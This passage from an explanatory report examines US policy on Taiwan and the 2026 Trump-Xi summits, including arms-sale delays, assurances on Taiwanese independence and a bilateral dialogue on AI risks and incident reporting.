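They want Taiwan to be harder to invade and the region to have more American forces that can survive a Chinese attack. But they also want Washington to be clear that it does not support independence and would accept any settlement the two sides reached peacefully. They warn against symbolic steps such as restoring formal relations with Taipei. They suggested that Lai's party consider suspending the independence clause in its charter. They also expect assurances from Beijing, whose threats make Taiwanese voters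 less willing to talk.

One argument they criticize is that the United States needs to keep Taiwan out of China's hands for strategic reasons. The Heritage Foundation calls Taiwan a "key node" in a chain of islands that is a core American interest. A Chinese reader could conclude that Washington would resist even a peaceful, voluntary unification. America's reliance on Taiwan's chips for its AI lead gives Beijing another reason to think so.

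Critics can reply that Beijing may accept assurances and keep arming. China's build-up continued after Clinton publicly reassured Beijing in 1998. This is evidence against expecting assurance to stop an arms race, but it is weaker evidence against the argument's main claim, that assurance helps prevent an attack. The argument also works only if Beijing believes the assurances.

### What Trump and Xi have said in 2026

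Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and neither government has announced an exchange of AI benefits for restraint over Taiwan. In Beijing in May, they adopted the phrase "strategic stability" for the relationship. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi's warnings about Taiwan were mostly familiar and that Beijing wanted Washington to "manage" Taipei's behaviour. The White House's summary of the visit left Taiwan out, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*. But Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked a lot about the island, and described a large arms package for Taipei as a "negotiating chip".

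On 24 September, at the White House, Xi urged Trump to oppose Taiwan independence. Gan and Jiang report that this was his first public call for the change, although China had asked privately in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) notes that the American summary again omitted Taiwan, while the Chinese one included it. Trump had also discussed the pending arms sale with Xi, playing it down as one of many that the United States makes, according to the Associated Press' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026). That conversation at least strains Reagan's assurance to Taipei about not consulting Beijing.

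The same summit set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later listed the aims, none of which mentioned Taiwan: preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

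The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States did not support independence. By that account, Trump kept the old formula, but the White House had not issued its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA found no written statement of this.

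They promised an action plan for "strategic stability" without publishing its contents. But three days before the meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

Taipei has had to judge US policy from Washington's actions. In late September its defence minister said that American arms sales policy had not changed, though a $14 billion package was on hold, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). On 4 December, after Trump attended a groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, a reporter asked him when he would decide on the package. He answered only that "we will make a decision", according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*. Congress's research service had just listed the delay as an issue for the next Congress to examine, and a House committee had approved a bill to speed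 up sales to Taiwan. A Chinese official who wanted a lasting limit on those sales could see that the president was able to withhold them, but that Congress might not let him commit to withholding them.
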